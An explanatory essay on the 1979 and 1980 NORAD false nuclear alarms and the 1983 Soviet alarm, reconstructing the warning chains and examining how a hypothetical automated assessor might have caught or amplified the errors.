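# Nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1983 as tests for automated situation assessment

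## How were warnings of a nuclear attack produced and judged?

In November 1979, test data appeared as a Soviet missile attack on the screens of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported five American missiles. That November, some in Moscow may have believed that a NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, was cover for a real nuclear strike. Would a computer assigned to judge the evidence have rejected the error in each case or made things worse?

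In 1979, an officer judging a warning of nuclear attack worked from numbers on a display. Those numbers came through a chain of sensors, computers and communication lines, any of which could add an error.

### The American chain

The best public description of this process is *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), written by two US senators who investigated a run of false alerts for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch, and the system compared each heat signature with earlier ones from Soviet missiles.

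Radars then tracked the missile itself. Pave Paws radars on the east and west coasts could detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes of launch. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, made up of older radars in Greenland, Alaska and England, would detect intercontinental missiles several minutes after the satellites did, and a radar in North Dakota would detect them towards the end of their flight. An intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes to arrive; one from a submarine could take less. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, the satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning, compared with about 15 from the radars of the early 1960s.

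The readings went to Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, where NORAD ran a computer complex called 427M. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, counted 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions in it. One segment handled communications with the sensors and the other command posts. Another received, processed and displayed the warning data, and sent out the results. GAO criticized the equipment. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had made NORAD use a standard military computer model that was badly suited to real-time work, and NORAD had put off 49 of its missile warning requirements because the system lacked capacity.

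Four command posts used the sensor data: NORAD; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, which served the President and the Secretary of Defense; and its alternate in Maryland. The satellites and Pave Paws sent their data directly to all four posts. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, which analysed the data and passed on the result.

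For a submarine-launched attack, a duty officer at SAC had two displays. One showed raw data from individual satellites and radars, and the other showed the processed picture that NORAD's central computer built from many sensors. For the older radars, he had only NORAD's version. Having both displays protected against a fault in NORAD's computer, provided that someone compared them before acting.

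An indication of a launch set off a formal conference between the posts. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985) an Air Force officer describes how this normally went. NORAD's command director contacted the sensor sites while the Pentagon opened a missile display conference with NORAD and SAC, and the director then told everybody whether the launch threatened North America. Pave Paws operators passed on, with the data, how far they trusted their own report. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, more senior people joined in a threat assessment conference. Above that stood the missile attack conference, which would have included the President. Hart and Goldwater give these counts:

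| Conference | Participants and purpose | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers; harmless detections and changes to the sensors | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat | Duty officers; detections that might threaten North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs; nature of the threat and first steps to protect the forces | 2 | 2 |
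| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the President | 0 | 0 |

A decaying rocket body, test data, a Soviet training launch and a faulty chip each caused one of the four threat assessment conferences. GAO lists a fifth conference, on 6 June 1980, when the chip failed again.

### Why most indications were false

Phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground can produce an infrared signature similar to a missile motor's, so the designers had to set a threshold. A high threshold excludes reflected sunlight, for example, but also missiles with faint plumes, while a low one lets in nearly everything. Missing an attack was the worse mistake, so the system stayed sensitive, which meant the officers held frequent conferences. Over the eighteen months they held 147 on possible threats, roughly one every four days, and about seven routine ones a day.

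Some of those detections were of real missiles, but a launch on its own was weak evidence of an attack because the Soviet Union regularly tested and trained with its weapons. Some years later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big Hole in NORAD* reported that the warning centre handled up to 600 actual launches a year worldwide.

A rough sum gives an idea of the difficulty. The base rate of an event is how often it occurs before one considers any particular evidence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a Soviet attack in those eighteen months was one in a thousand, and that an attack would certainly have led to a conference. Against 147 indications that meant no attack, one would then expect a thousandth of an indication that did, so the odds against any single one were about 147,000 to 1. To bring them to even, further evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 147,000: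 it would have to be that many times more probable if an attack was real than if it was not. (A display of several hundred missiles is hardly a typical member of the 147, and would start from better odds.)

Evidence of that strength usually comes from dual phenomenology, the confirmation of an attack by two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, such as infrared satellites and radar. Sunlight can cause a false detection in an infrared telescope but gives no radar echo, while a piece of old rocket can cause one on radar but has no burning motor for the telescope to detect. If the errors are independent, their probabilities multiply, so two sensors that each go wrong in one hour out of a thousand will go wrong together in one hour out of a million. Hart and Goldwater call this cross-check a fundamental part of the American design. Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that normally "no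 significant action" followed until a source other than the satellites had confirmed the sighting, though it makes a potentially large exception for early and substantial evidence from a single source.

The multiplication fails when one fault corrupts several apparently separate sources at once, which is called a common-cause failure. NORAD's own computer was an obvious place for one, because a fault in the machine that combined satellite and radar data could make it show an attack that both seemed to confirm. Something physical had prompted all the routine conferences, either a detection or a change to the sensors, but Hart and Goldwater also mention false messages that arose inside the computers and communications equipment with no outside cause. NORAD spokesmen thought this might happen two or three times a year. Nobody had kept records of these messages until June 1980.

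### Launch on warning

The time available to sort out such errors depended on what a government meant to do with a warning. Launch on warning is a policy of firing missiles after the warning system has detected an attack and before any warhead lands. The policy is attractive because the attacker cannot destroy missiles that have already left their silos. But it requires detecting the attack by satellite, waiting for radar, holding the conferences, getting the President's decision and sending the order to the crews, all within the incoming missiles' flight time. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated that the President would have three to seven minutes to decide. This estimate is second-hand, from a memoir by Robert Gates that the National Security Archive quotes, but it is consistent with the flight time and the time needed for the other steps.

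From the late 1970s, American war plans included an option to launch under attack. Bruce Blair, who wrote several of the major studies of accidental nuclear war, thought this had weakened the older safeguard of confirming that an attack was in progress or had already struck. The National Security Archive (2019) notes his concern about the Minuteman missiles, which were on such high alert that a warning system failure might lead to an accidental launch.

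The best argument for having a machine judge warnings is the short time available for a response. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, argues that with so little time, the procedures for assessing the information and deciding on a response "have to be almost automatic". He adds that the warning system then needs an unprecedented degree of reliability, because a false alarm leaves little or no time to recognise the error, let alone correct it.

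### The Soviet chain

Almost no documents exist on the Soviet side. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs the procedure from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, and its details are less certain than those of the American procedure.

Soviet warnings also began with satellites. The Oko system started limited operations in 1978 and went on combat duty in 1982, and seven of its satellites were working in September 1983. Their sensors could detect a burning missile motor against space, but not against the Earth's surface. A computer at Serpukhov-15, the satellite command centre south-west of Moscow, processed the signals and produced an assessment. Alarms had different grades, such as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. Operators could check an alarm against a picture from the satellites.

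The report went from Serpukhov-15 to the command post of the early-warning army, which added its own assessment, then to the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces, and then to the General Staff. Some alarms seem to have gone all the way up automatically, ahead of the officers' judgement, so an alarm might reach Moscow before a Soviet officer near the bottom of the chain could report his doubts about it. In the American system, by contrast, staff at four posts looked at much the same data and talked to one another.

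If the General Staff accepted a warning, its duty officer would have called the political and military leaders into a conference. They could issue a preliminary command, which made a launch physically possible without ordering one.

The Soviet Union also had early-warning radars, but it had no forward sites comparable to those in Greenland or England, so its radars would detect incoming missiles late. Dual phenomenology existed in principle, but by the time the radars confirmed a satellite warning, few minutes would remain to act on it. Podvig gives geography as one reason the Soviet Union, after considering launch on warning, rejected it and chose to wait for nuclear explosions on its territory.

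### What a machine could take over

Warning of a nuclear attack and responding to it involve several jobs that are easy to confuse. Detecting means registering a missile's heat plume or a radar echo. Assessing means deciding whether the signal came from a missile or a reflection, whether a launch is a test or an attack, and how many missiles are involved. Recommending means proposing a response. The American system separated assessment from response: NORAD judged the threat, while SAC controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Hart and Goldwater wanted to keep this separation because both jobs would have to be done under enormous tension and required different considerations. They found nobody who disagreed, but admitted that the question had received little or no formal study.

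An automated assessor is any computer system that judges what warning data or intelligence mean, as distinct from a sensor that only detects. The computer at Serpukhov-15 fits this definition because it turned satellite signals into an assessment by itself. In the American chain, machines matched heat signatures and calculated where missiles would land, and people decided whether North America was under attack.

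The simplest kind of assessor applies fixed rules written by engineers, for instance that a heat source of a certain brightness and duration is a missile. Its makers can inspect every rule, but it will fail on whatever they did not think of. A classifier learns to distinguish categories from a large set of examples with labels such as "missile" or "sunlight". NORAD could have supplied plenty of false indications, but it had no data from real attacks, so those examples would have had to come from simulations. A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and can answer questions and write assessments in words. It could use material that a program built around sensor readings cannot, such as the duty log, an intelligence summary, and the state of diplomacy that week. It might not weigh this material sensibly, and if the people who wrote the reports were frightened,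 the text it assessed would reflect their fear.

An assessor, human or machine, overrides a warning if it judges the warning false although the sensor or display reports an attack. It amplifies a false warning or a mistaken fear if it passes it on with more confidence than the evidence supports. Overriding is not always good, since a machine that called every warning false would have been right about all 147 possible threats in the American count but would also have dismissed a real attack. A program can amplify a warning without inventing anything. If it reports a doubtful signal simply as "missile attack", the officer who reads those words further up cannot tell how doubtful the signal was.

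The alarms of November 1979 and September 1983 test how an assessor handles faulty data, since evidence from other sensors bore directly on whether missiles were in the air. Able Archer was a real exercise, so the difficulty lay in judging NATO's intentions. The Soviet Union was already looking for signs of a surprise Western nuclear attack through RYAN, an intelligence programme that dated from 1981. An analyst in Moscow could have had every observation right and still misjudged what NATO meant to do, and data from another sensor would not have helped.

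## Would an automated assessor have caught the false attack at NORAD in 1979?

NORAD investigated the alarm of 9 November 1979 much as the Air Force investigates a plane crash. A review board spent four months on it, and in March 1980 NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), sent its report to the Air Force Chief of Staff. The failure involved a device called the Message Generator Recorder, but the board could not reproduce the failure, even in a final test that February. In his covering letter, Hartinger left open whether a person, a computer or both were to blame. According to the National Security Archive, a request to declassify the report itself was still pending in 2012.

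The fullest account from the time is in *NORAD False Alarm*, by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), a set of memos prepared for President Carter less than two weeks after the alarm. William Odom was Brzezinski's military assistant. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, wrote the long memo that explains what happened.

A test attack scenario had got into the software behind the missile warning display in Cheyenne Mountain. The system treated it like any other warning and sent it automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's duty staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid, while an officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference.

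SAC and the Pentagon also received data directly from some of the sensors. In less than a minute, their officers had noticed things that could not occur in a real mass attack, and NORAD's own staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute. The infrared satellites and their communication links were working normally, but the satellites showed none of the launches that appeared on the display. The radars were also working and had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although the display showed over 200 approaching.

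Ten fighters still took off, according to the National Security Archive, as did the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war. It left without President Carter or Defense Secretary Brown. Brown listed these take-offs among the mistakes and told Carter that the procedures for them were under review.

The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* adds two times that Brown does not give, and together the accounts allow a rough timeline:

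| Time after the first warning | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Test scenario appears on NORAD's display and goes out to other command centres | Brown's memo |
| Under 1 minute | Officers at SAC and the Pentagon notice anomalies | Brown's memo |
| About 1 minute | NORAD's staff notice inconsistencies | Brown's memo |
| 3 minutes | Test data stops | Air Force Historical Foundation |
| Under 6 minutes | Threat assessment conference judges the warning false | Brown's memo |
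| 8 minutes | NORAD gives its assessment that no attack is under way | Air Force Historical Foundation |
| Not recorded | Ten fighters and the command aircraft take off | National Security Archive |

### Where the accounts conflict

Newspapers reported at the time that somebody at NORAD had loaded a training tape by mistake, and UPI (2019) still described the cause as a missile launch drill. The National Security Archive calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion. Software that simulated a Soviet attack was being used to test the 427M computers, and the simulated attack appeared on the regular warning display for reasons nobody could explain. A tape may well have been involved, because the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), which briefed the NATO allies, mentions a recorded test scenario. But the claim that a careless operator picked up the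 wrong tape lacks support.

The number of missiles varies even more. A National Security Archive headline gives 1,400, which is compatible with Brown's figure because he counted only the missiles from submarines. The figures of 250 and 2,200 come from a story about Brzezinski in Robert Gates's memoirs. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the President, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches.

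It is doubtful whether the call happened in November. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates it to 9 November, as does Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). The Arms Control Association tells the story in nearly the same words but dates it to 3 June 1980, when a faulty chip caused another alarm. June seems more likely. Hart and Goldwater time the start of the June alarm at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and the chip was replacing zeros with the digit 2, which could easily produce a number like 2,200. Odom also described listening to that night's conference call as "eerie". However, Gates blames exercise tapes, which points to November, and a chip that wrote only twos does not explain the figure of 250. Gates was retelling someone else's memory and may have merged two nights. The call is therefore poor evidence of how close the November alarm came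 to the President.

Six minutes and eight minutes can both be right if the conference reached its conclusion first and NORAD issued a formal assessment afterwards. The sources conflict more seriously over what NORAD concluded. According to the Archive's headline, NORAD decided after eight minutes that an attack was under way, but the Air Force Historical Foundation says the opposite. The Foundation's version fits what NORAD officers told Senator Hart that December, which was that they had seen a very high probability of a false warning almost from the start. Perhaps someone left out a "no" by mistake, but that is a guess.

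Sources also disagree about whether the nuclear forces went on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered any higher alert for the nuclear forces, and the State Department told the allies the same in a telegram. The telegram proves little, because it was meant to reassure people. It also attributes the fighters' take-off to an earlier alert, but Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these accidents in detail, found that there had been no such alert. Brown's account is stronger evidence, because he gave it in a top secret memo to a president who could have checked it. Bomber crews did start their engines in June 1980, and later writers may have mistakenly placed this in November 1979.

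### What Moscow made of it

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, learned that the Americans had reacted to a false warning of an attack. In *Oral Message by L. I. Brezhnev to President Carter* (1979), he called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and asked what kind of mechanism could allow it. He was also troubled by press reports that nobody had informed Carter or the Secretary of Defense about it.

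In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed this as the opening of a propaganda campaign to disrupt NATO's December decision on new nuclear missiles in Europe. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, disagreed, pointing out in a State Department (1979) memo that Washington would be worried too if a Soviet false alert had sent up a dozen planes. He added that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. The American reply, delivered on 4 December, nonetheless called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable".

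Shulman's point also applies to machines. Although the missiles were imaginary, the aircraft were real, so a Soviet assessor that detected them would have had accurate evidence of American military activity and no obvious innocent explanation for it. It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence noticed anything before the newspapers reported it.

### With only the display to go on

No automated assessor judged the November warning, so the answer here is inferred from the documents, and it depends mostly on what data the assessor would have received.

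The hardest case is an assessor that receives only the processed display. People can sometimes reject a warning because the attack makes no sense. Five weeks before the false attack at NORAD, a west coast radar had reported with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon, as Odom told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). The object was the decaying rocket body. It is hard to see why the Soviet Union would start a nuclear war by firing one missile into the sea.

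The November scenario contained no such clue. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes it as looking unmistakably like an all-out attack on American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. A good test scenario has to look like a real attack, so the more realistic the engineers made it, the less an assessor could learn from how plausible the attack looked.

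Suppose, as before, that the chance of a Soviet attack over eighteen months was one in a thousand, and that the chance of a full-scale test scenario leaking onto the live display in that time was one in a hundred. If an attack and a leak would produce the same picture, seeing that picture doesn't change the relative odds, which remain 10 to 1 in favour of a leak. That still leaves about a 9% chance of an attack, far too high to ignore. Both numbers are invented, and in 1979 nobody had the records to estimate the second.

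Much depends on whether the program's designers thought of a leak. If the program can choose only among a missile attack, a harmless launch and a natural phenomenon such as sunlight, it would have to classify 1,400 missiles on a plausible course as an attack, which would reinforce the false warning.

A language model might do slightly better, since it could consider that there was no military confrontation with Moscow that week, which made an attack less likely. But the United States had built the warning system partly to detect a surprise attack, so the lack of a confrontation could not rule one out. With only the display, an assessor could at best report that it could not distinguish an attack from a test and that someone should check the sensors.

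### The trouble with training on simulated attacks

A classifier would probably have done worst of all. Its only examples of a mass attack would have come from simulations, so it would have learned to distinguish ordinary sensor data from simulated attacks. On 9 November its input would have been a simulated attack, which it would probably have classified as a real one.

The false attack could therefore have very closely resembled the simulated attacks used to train the classifier, and might even have been among them. "Attack" would then have been the answer its makers had trained it to give. They would have had little warning of the problem, because they would have tested the classifier on simulated attacks too, and it would have scored very well.

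Adding a category for leaked tests does not help by itself, because its examples would look the same on the display as real attacks, and no classifier can separate identical inputs that have different labels. The classifier needs more information, such as the sensors' own data or a record of where the input came from.

A simple check might have worked even with only the data on the display. NORAD could have kept a library of its test scenarios and compared every large apparent attack with it. A real attack might resemble a scenario in its general plan, but it would be very unlikely to match one missile for missile and second for second, so such a match would be strong evidence that test data had leaked. The check would miss any scenario that was not in the library or that the test software varied at random each time.

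### With the sensors' own data

If the assessor also received the raw sensor data, it could easily catch the false attack with a fixed rule. The rule would report a fault whenever the display showed a mass attack but working satellites showed no launches. The officers reached their conclusion in essentially this way, and a computer could apply the rule within seconds.

Suppose the satellites would miss a mass attack, while appearing to work normally, once in a thousand times, and the radars would miss the submarine missiles once in a hundred. If the two failures are independent, an attack would get past both only once in 100,000 times. In a leak, both would normally show nothing, so the odds of 10 to 1 in favour of a leak become a million to 1.

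That result depends on knowing that the sensors worked. "No launches" and "no data" can both appear as a zero in a computer, but only the first is evidence against an attack, and an enemy might well begin by disabling the satellites. According to Brown's memo, the satellites, their links and the radars were all operating normally. An automated assessor would need the status of these systems as a separate input.

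The older radars would not have detected intercontinental missiles within the first minute, so the lack of radar detections in that minute was not evidence against an attack. For most of the missiles on the display, the early evidence had to come from the satellites.

The rule also has to compare the number of missiles detected with the number reported. Sagan argued that the false alert could have turned out worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment. The satellites would then have detected real launches. If a program checked only for the presence of launches, two test missiles would have counted as confirmation of 1,400. Comparing the totals would have shown that nearly all of the reported missiles were missing.

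An assessor also cannot simply trust sensors over the display. A program that always relied on raw sensor data would have rejected the false warning in November but accepted the one in October, which a radar had reported with high confidence. Odom told Brzezinski afterwards that the experience was "chilling" and had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes before impact, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

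With this access, an automated assessor would very probably have overridden the November warning. The benefit would have been modest, since people at three command posts noticed the problem within about a minute. A quicker assessment might have kept the fighters and the command aircraft on the ground.

### When everything passes through one computer

The assessor might receive separate feeds labelled "satellites" and "radars" that both pass through NORAD's central computer. This arrangement is realistic because an engineer adding an assessor would be tempted to connect it where all the data already came together. GAO found that the simulated data had entered the segment that processed and displayed the warnings.

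If the test software filled both feeds, they would agree perfectly, and the assessor would mistake a common-cause failure for dual phenomenology.

Suppose again that two sensors' independent errors would coincide in one hour out of a million, but that the computer also sends test data down both feeds in one hour out of 10,000. False agreement then happens about a hundred times as often as the assessor's designers expected, and nearly all of it comes from the computer. An assessor that multiplied the sensors' error probabilities as if the errors were independent would overstate its evidence by a factor of a hundred. Adding more sensors on the same computer would raise its confidence but barely reduce false agreement.

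The command centres were all displaying the output of the same computer, so four identical screens were no stronger evidence than one. Wright notes that the warning did not look like a local glitch because it appeared at several centres at once. A program that treated the screens as four independent sources would have given the false warning more weight.

In this arrangement the assessor would probably have done worse than the officers, who could look at the direct data or telephone a radar site. To do as well, it would have needed at least one source of information that did not pass through NORAD's computer, and a record of which sources did.

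### The repairs

NORAD had seen the danger of testing on a live system. Its officers told Senator Hart that they had asked for a separate test computer but had been refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Pentagon banned connecting the test computer to the main system without coordinating in advance and warning everyone concerned. Brown told Carter that this had made a recurrence impossible.

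Funding also became available for a separate test facility. Hart and Goldwater report that the approvals, which would normally have taken 12 to 18 months, took less than two months. The facility had no electrical or physical connection to Cheyenne Mountain and began limited operation on 29 September 1980. GAO put the cost at $16 million and judged that this type of false alert should not happen again.

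Before the facility opened, test data was mistaken for real data twice more. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March 1980, engineers were testing a Pave Paws radar on the west coast that was not yet in service. Two simulations went well, but in the third the radar's computer treated one simulated target as real and sent it to NORAD, which called a missile display conference within about a minute.

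The next day NORAD was testing the link to the warning satellites with SAC and the Pentagon. An operator at a ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, and the test data went out as real. William Perry, the under secretary for research and engineering, blamed the order the operator had received. The organisers had notified everyone 72 hours in advance, turned on warning lights and kept a voice line open, so the participants recognised the error immediately. No forces reacted on either day.

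These errors were small, but they show a weakness in the comparison with raw sensor data. In March the false data came from a radar site and a satellite ground station, where an assessor would look for confirmation, and the two errors happened less than a day apart. If two larger simulations had entered the feeds in the same way at the same time, the satellite and radar data would both have shown an attack, even with no fault in NORAD's computer.

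A separate facility for testing software would not have prevented either error, because one involved a test of the radar itself and the other a test of the live links. A few years later, GAO's testimony *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* attributed the earlier false warnings to a faulty chip and lax test procedures, and reported that false events were still occurring.

### Would a label have been better than judgement?

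An automated assessor would probably have caught this kind of error if the test software had marked every message as simulated from the start and every computer along the way had preserved the mark. The display in Cheyenne Mountain could then have shown the attack under a large "TEST" sign, or not shown it as live at all. Even an assessor with only the display would have had enough information to recognize the test, and no aircraft would have had to take off while people compared screens.

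The March errors show that such a label would have to be inside each message, where it would not depend on a switch, and would have to survive processing. The operator's switch in Australia decided whether a whole stream of data counted as a test, so one wrong movement changed the status of everything in it. At the radar site, the computer confused a simulated target with a real one while processing them, so anything a computer calculated from simulated data would also have to be labelled as simulated.

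Labeling test data also carries a risk. If a real detection were marked as a test by mistake, an assessor that relied on the mark would dismiss a real attack, and an enemy who could forge the mark could hide an attack the same way. It would be safer for the mark to prevent an automatic alarm but for the assessor to still check the other sensors.

Labelling test data would also not prevent false alarms caused by sunlight, old rocket bodies or broken chips. Of the five threat assessment conferences on GAO's list, correct labelling would have prevented only the one on 9 November.

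## How well did human judgement work in the false alarms of June 1980?

In June 1980 a broken chip at NORAD caused false alarms twice in four days. Officers doubted the data almost at once, as they had in November 1979, when officers at three command posts noticed the problem within about a minute. The 1979 case supports the belief that people reliably catch a machine's errors, but on both days in June 1980 bomber crews started their engines despite the officers' doubts.

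### The fault

NORAD sent messages to the other command posts continuously so that each post could see that its line was working. These filler messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A minicomputer called a multiplexer assembled them, and one of its chips, worth 46 cents, began replacing some of the zeros with the digit 2. Hart and Goldwater report that the chip changed digits at random and that the errors went to random posts, so a post might see 2, 200 or 2,020 missiles.

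Borning (1987) points out in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that the messages carried none of the standard checks for transmission errors. NORAD could not see the mistake because its own screens, which received their data by another route, never showed a false missile, and it had no display of what it was sending to everyone else.

The chip first malfunctioned on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the alternate command post in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. Nobody alerted any forces, but NORAD began a technical investigation. The chip explanation has two weak points. A chip that wrote only twos could not have produced the 9,000. NORAD also could not get the suspected circuit to fail again in tests, as Defense Secretary Brown told President Carter in July, according to the National Security Archive.

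### Thirty-three minutes on 3 June

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) pieces together the sequence of events from declassified documents. The table gives times in Washington time, most of them from a July 1980 NORAD talking paper, *3-6 June False Indications*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later. SAC telephones NORAD, which has no sign of a launch |
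| 02:27 | SAC's duty controller sends the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:29 | SAC's display has cleared; crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
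| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally answers that there is no attack |
| 02:57 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 02:58 | SAC ends its alert |

Among the official accounts, only Hart and Goldwater's report has the telephone call at 02:25. Borning, who drew mainly on that report, repeats it. He also writes that the alert ended after 3 minutes and 12 seconds, but NORAD's paper and Brown's memo to Carter, which are closer to the event, both give its length as about half an hour.

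SAC's controller was under instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack, whether or not he believed the display. About 100 B-52 crews started their engines. According to a White House fact sheet from that week, the President's emergency command aircraft taxied out for take-off at Andrews Air Force Base, and a senior watch officer held it there after the missiles vanished from the Pentagon's display.

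The threat assessment conference is harder to explain. The duty officer called it nine minutes after NORAD had judged the information false. According to Hart and Goldwater, every command post already agreed by then that it was false, and he wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation "way too generous" and asks why nobody could have ended the incident much earlier. Pacific Command launched its aircraft in response to the conference, and the plane stayed up for several hours.

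### The second alarm

NORAD then set up its computers as they had been on 3 June, hoping the fault would recur so that engineers could trace it. It also installed software to recognise the error and stop the false data going out. This software was in effect a very small automated assessor, built to catch one known fault.

On 6 June the fault came back and the software did not detect it. SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, and within seconds the Pentagon's showed 6 and the alternate post's showed 2,020. Two minutes later SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. Since the first alarm, the posts had kept a telephone line open between them for this situation.

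NORAD formally rejected the warning after three and a half minutes, and the missile display conference ended half a minute later. False numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes, and SAC ended its alert three minutes after they stopped. GAO probably made a mistake in listing a threat assessment conference for this day. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo William Odom wrote that afternoon, puts the response below that level, and Podvig also thinks GAO was wrong.

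### What a machine could have done faster

Air Force personnel gave the senators' investigators three reasons for rejecting the data: the sensors had detected no missiles, the display followed no logical pattern, and the posts were receiving different numbers.

A program could have checked the sensors almost instantly, using the same comparison that would have exposed the false attack of 1979. This would have worked even for the 2,020 intercontinental missiles that the older radars had supposedly detected. SAC had no direct data from those radars, but it had direct data from the satellites, which would have detected that many launches.

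Simple arithmetic could have exposed some of the illogical pattern. Shortly after 02:39, the Pentagon's display showed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already landed. No display had shown an intercontinental missile that night before 02:31, and such a missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. A fixed rule could have rejected the reported landings if an engineer had thought to write it.

The digits were also a clue, because every missile count in the table consists of twos and zeros. Only 16 of the 10,000 numbers from 0000 to 9999 do. If a real attack were equally likely to produce any of the 10,000, the chance of such a count would be 0.16%. With the broken chip it would be close to certain, so a single reading would favour the fault by a likelihood ratio of about 600. A program could have used this only if somebody had told it that a chip might write twos, and the 9,000 on 28 May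 and the 6 on 6 June would have counted against that explanation.

Comparing the displays at the different posts took people the longest, because they had to talk to one another. A computer connected to all four displays would have detected the mismatch immediately. It would still have needed to tolerate some harmless differences. GAO told Congress in 1985 that NORAD's computers and those at the other posts did not process data identically and could produce different assessments from the same input.

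An assessor's location would also have mattered. One inside Cheyenne Mountain would have received no sign of an attack and correctly reported none. But if its report had gone out through the multiplexer, the same chip could have corrupted it.

More speed would probably not have changed much, though. In the Department of Defense memo *False Missile Alert* (7 June 1980), Brown told Carter that the duty officers had been aware from the beginning that each alarm was probably false. The crews started their engines because the controller had no instruction to wait for anyone's assessment. The rule later changed to one that a computer could follow as easily as an officer. According to NORAD's talking paper, SAC would no longer raise its posture until NORAD had expressed enough confidence in the warning or a sensor had reported an attack directly.

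### Did the human safeguards work?

Brown (1980) thought human judgement had worked. In *False Missile Alerts*, a memo of 13 June, he argued that a partly automated system would sometimes mislead, and that the Pentagon had therefore made "human safeguards" an integral part of it. He was confident that these safeguards would catch every false alert, whatever its cause, and saw no chance of an irreversible step. Hart and Goldwater also concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people correctly evaluated the machines' errors. They considered it prudent to have started the bombers' engines, since aircraft had only minutes to escape a real attack and many further decisions were required before they could be sent on a nuclear mission.

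The United States probably did not come close to launching its missiles in June 1980. Even Borning, a critic of launch on warning, thought it was "nowhere near" doing so. GAO wrote in 1981 that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, but it offered no evidence of one. Pentagon officials said they had seen no discernible rise in Soviet readiness after 3 June.

Brown's larger claim goes well beyond the evidence. He was proposing answers to questions about the alarms, and six days earlier he had told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious". The record of success was also short. Counting November 1979 and 28 May, people had recently faced four computer-generated attack warnings without doing anything irreversible. If they failed one time in ten, they would still get through four such alarms without a failure about two times in three.

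In his study of these accidents, which the National Security Archive summarises, Scott Sagan argued that officials might have launched the bombers or done worse if there had been serious political tension. US-Soviet relations were already bad in June 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the officers still dismissed the data. But there was no military confrontation that week, so his argument about a crisis remains untested.

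Sagan's criticism of the organisation has better support. He regarded the alarms as "normal accidents", which complex systems will occasionally produce whatever their operators do, and complained that officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless individual instead of the design. GAO's findings support him on the design, because it attributed the June failures partly to insufficient software checks on outgoing warnings. Any chip can fail, but NORAD had chosen to send a blank attack warning down the line all day without checking that it was still blank when it left. NORAD later replaced the blank warning with an ordinary test message, added error checks and gave its own staff a display of what was going out.

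*An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) instead attributes the absence of disaster mostly to the very conservative way engineers built nuclear command systems. Leveson, an engineer at MIT, wants to keep AI out of these systems because nobody can yet assure that it is safe. The unchecked filler messages fit poorly with this account of the engineering, but the direct lines from the sensors to each post support it. Without those lines, SAC's officers would have had little except a telephone call to check NORAD's numbers against.

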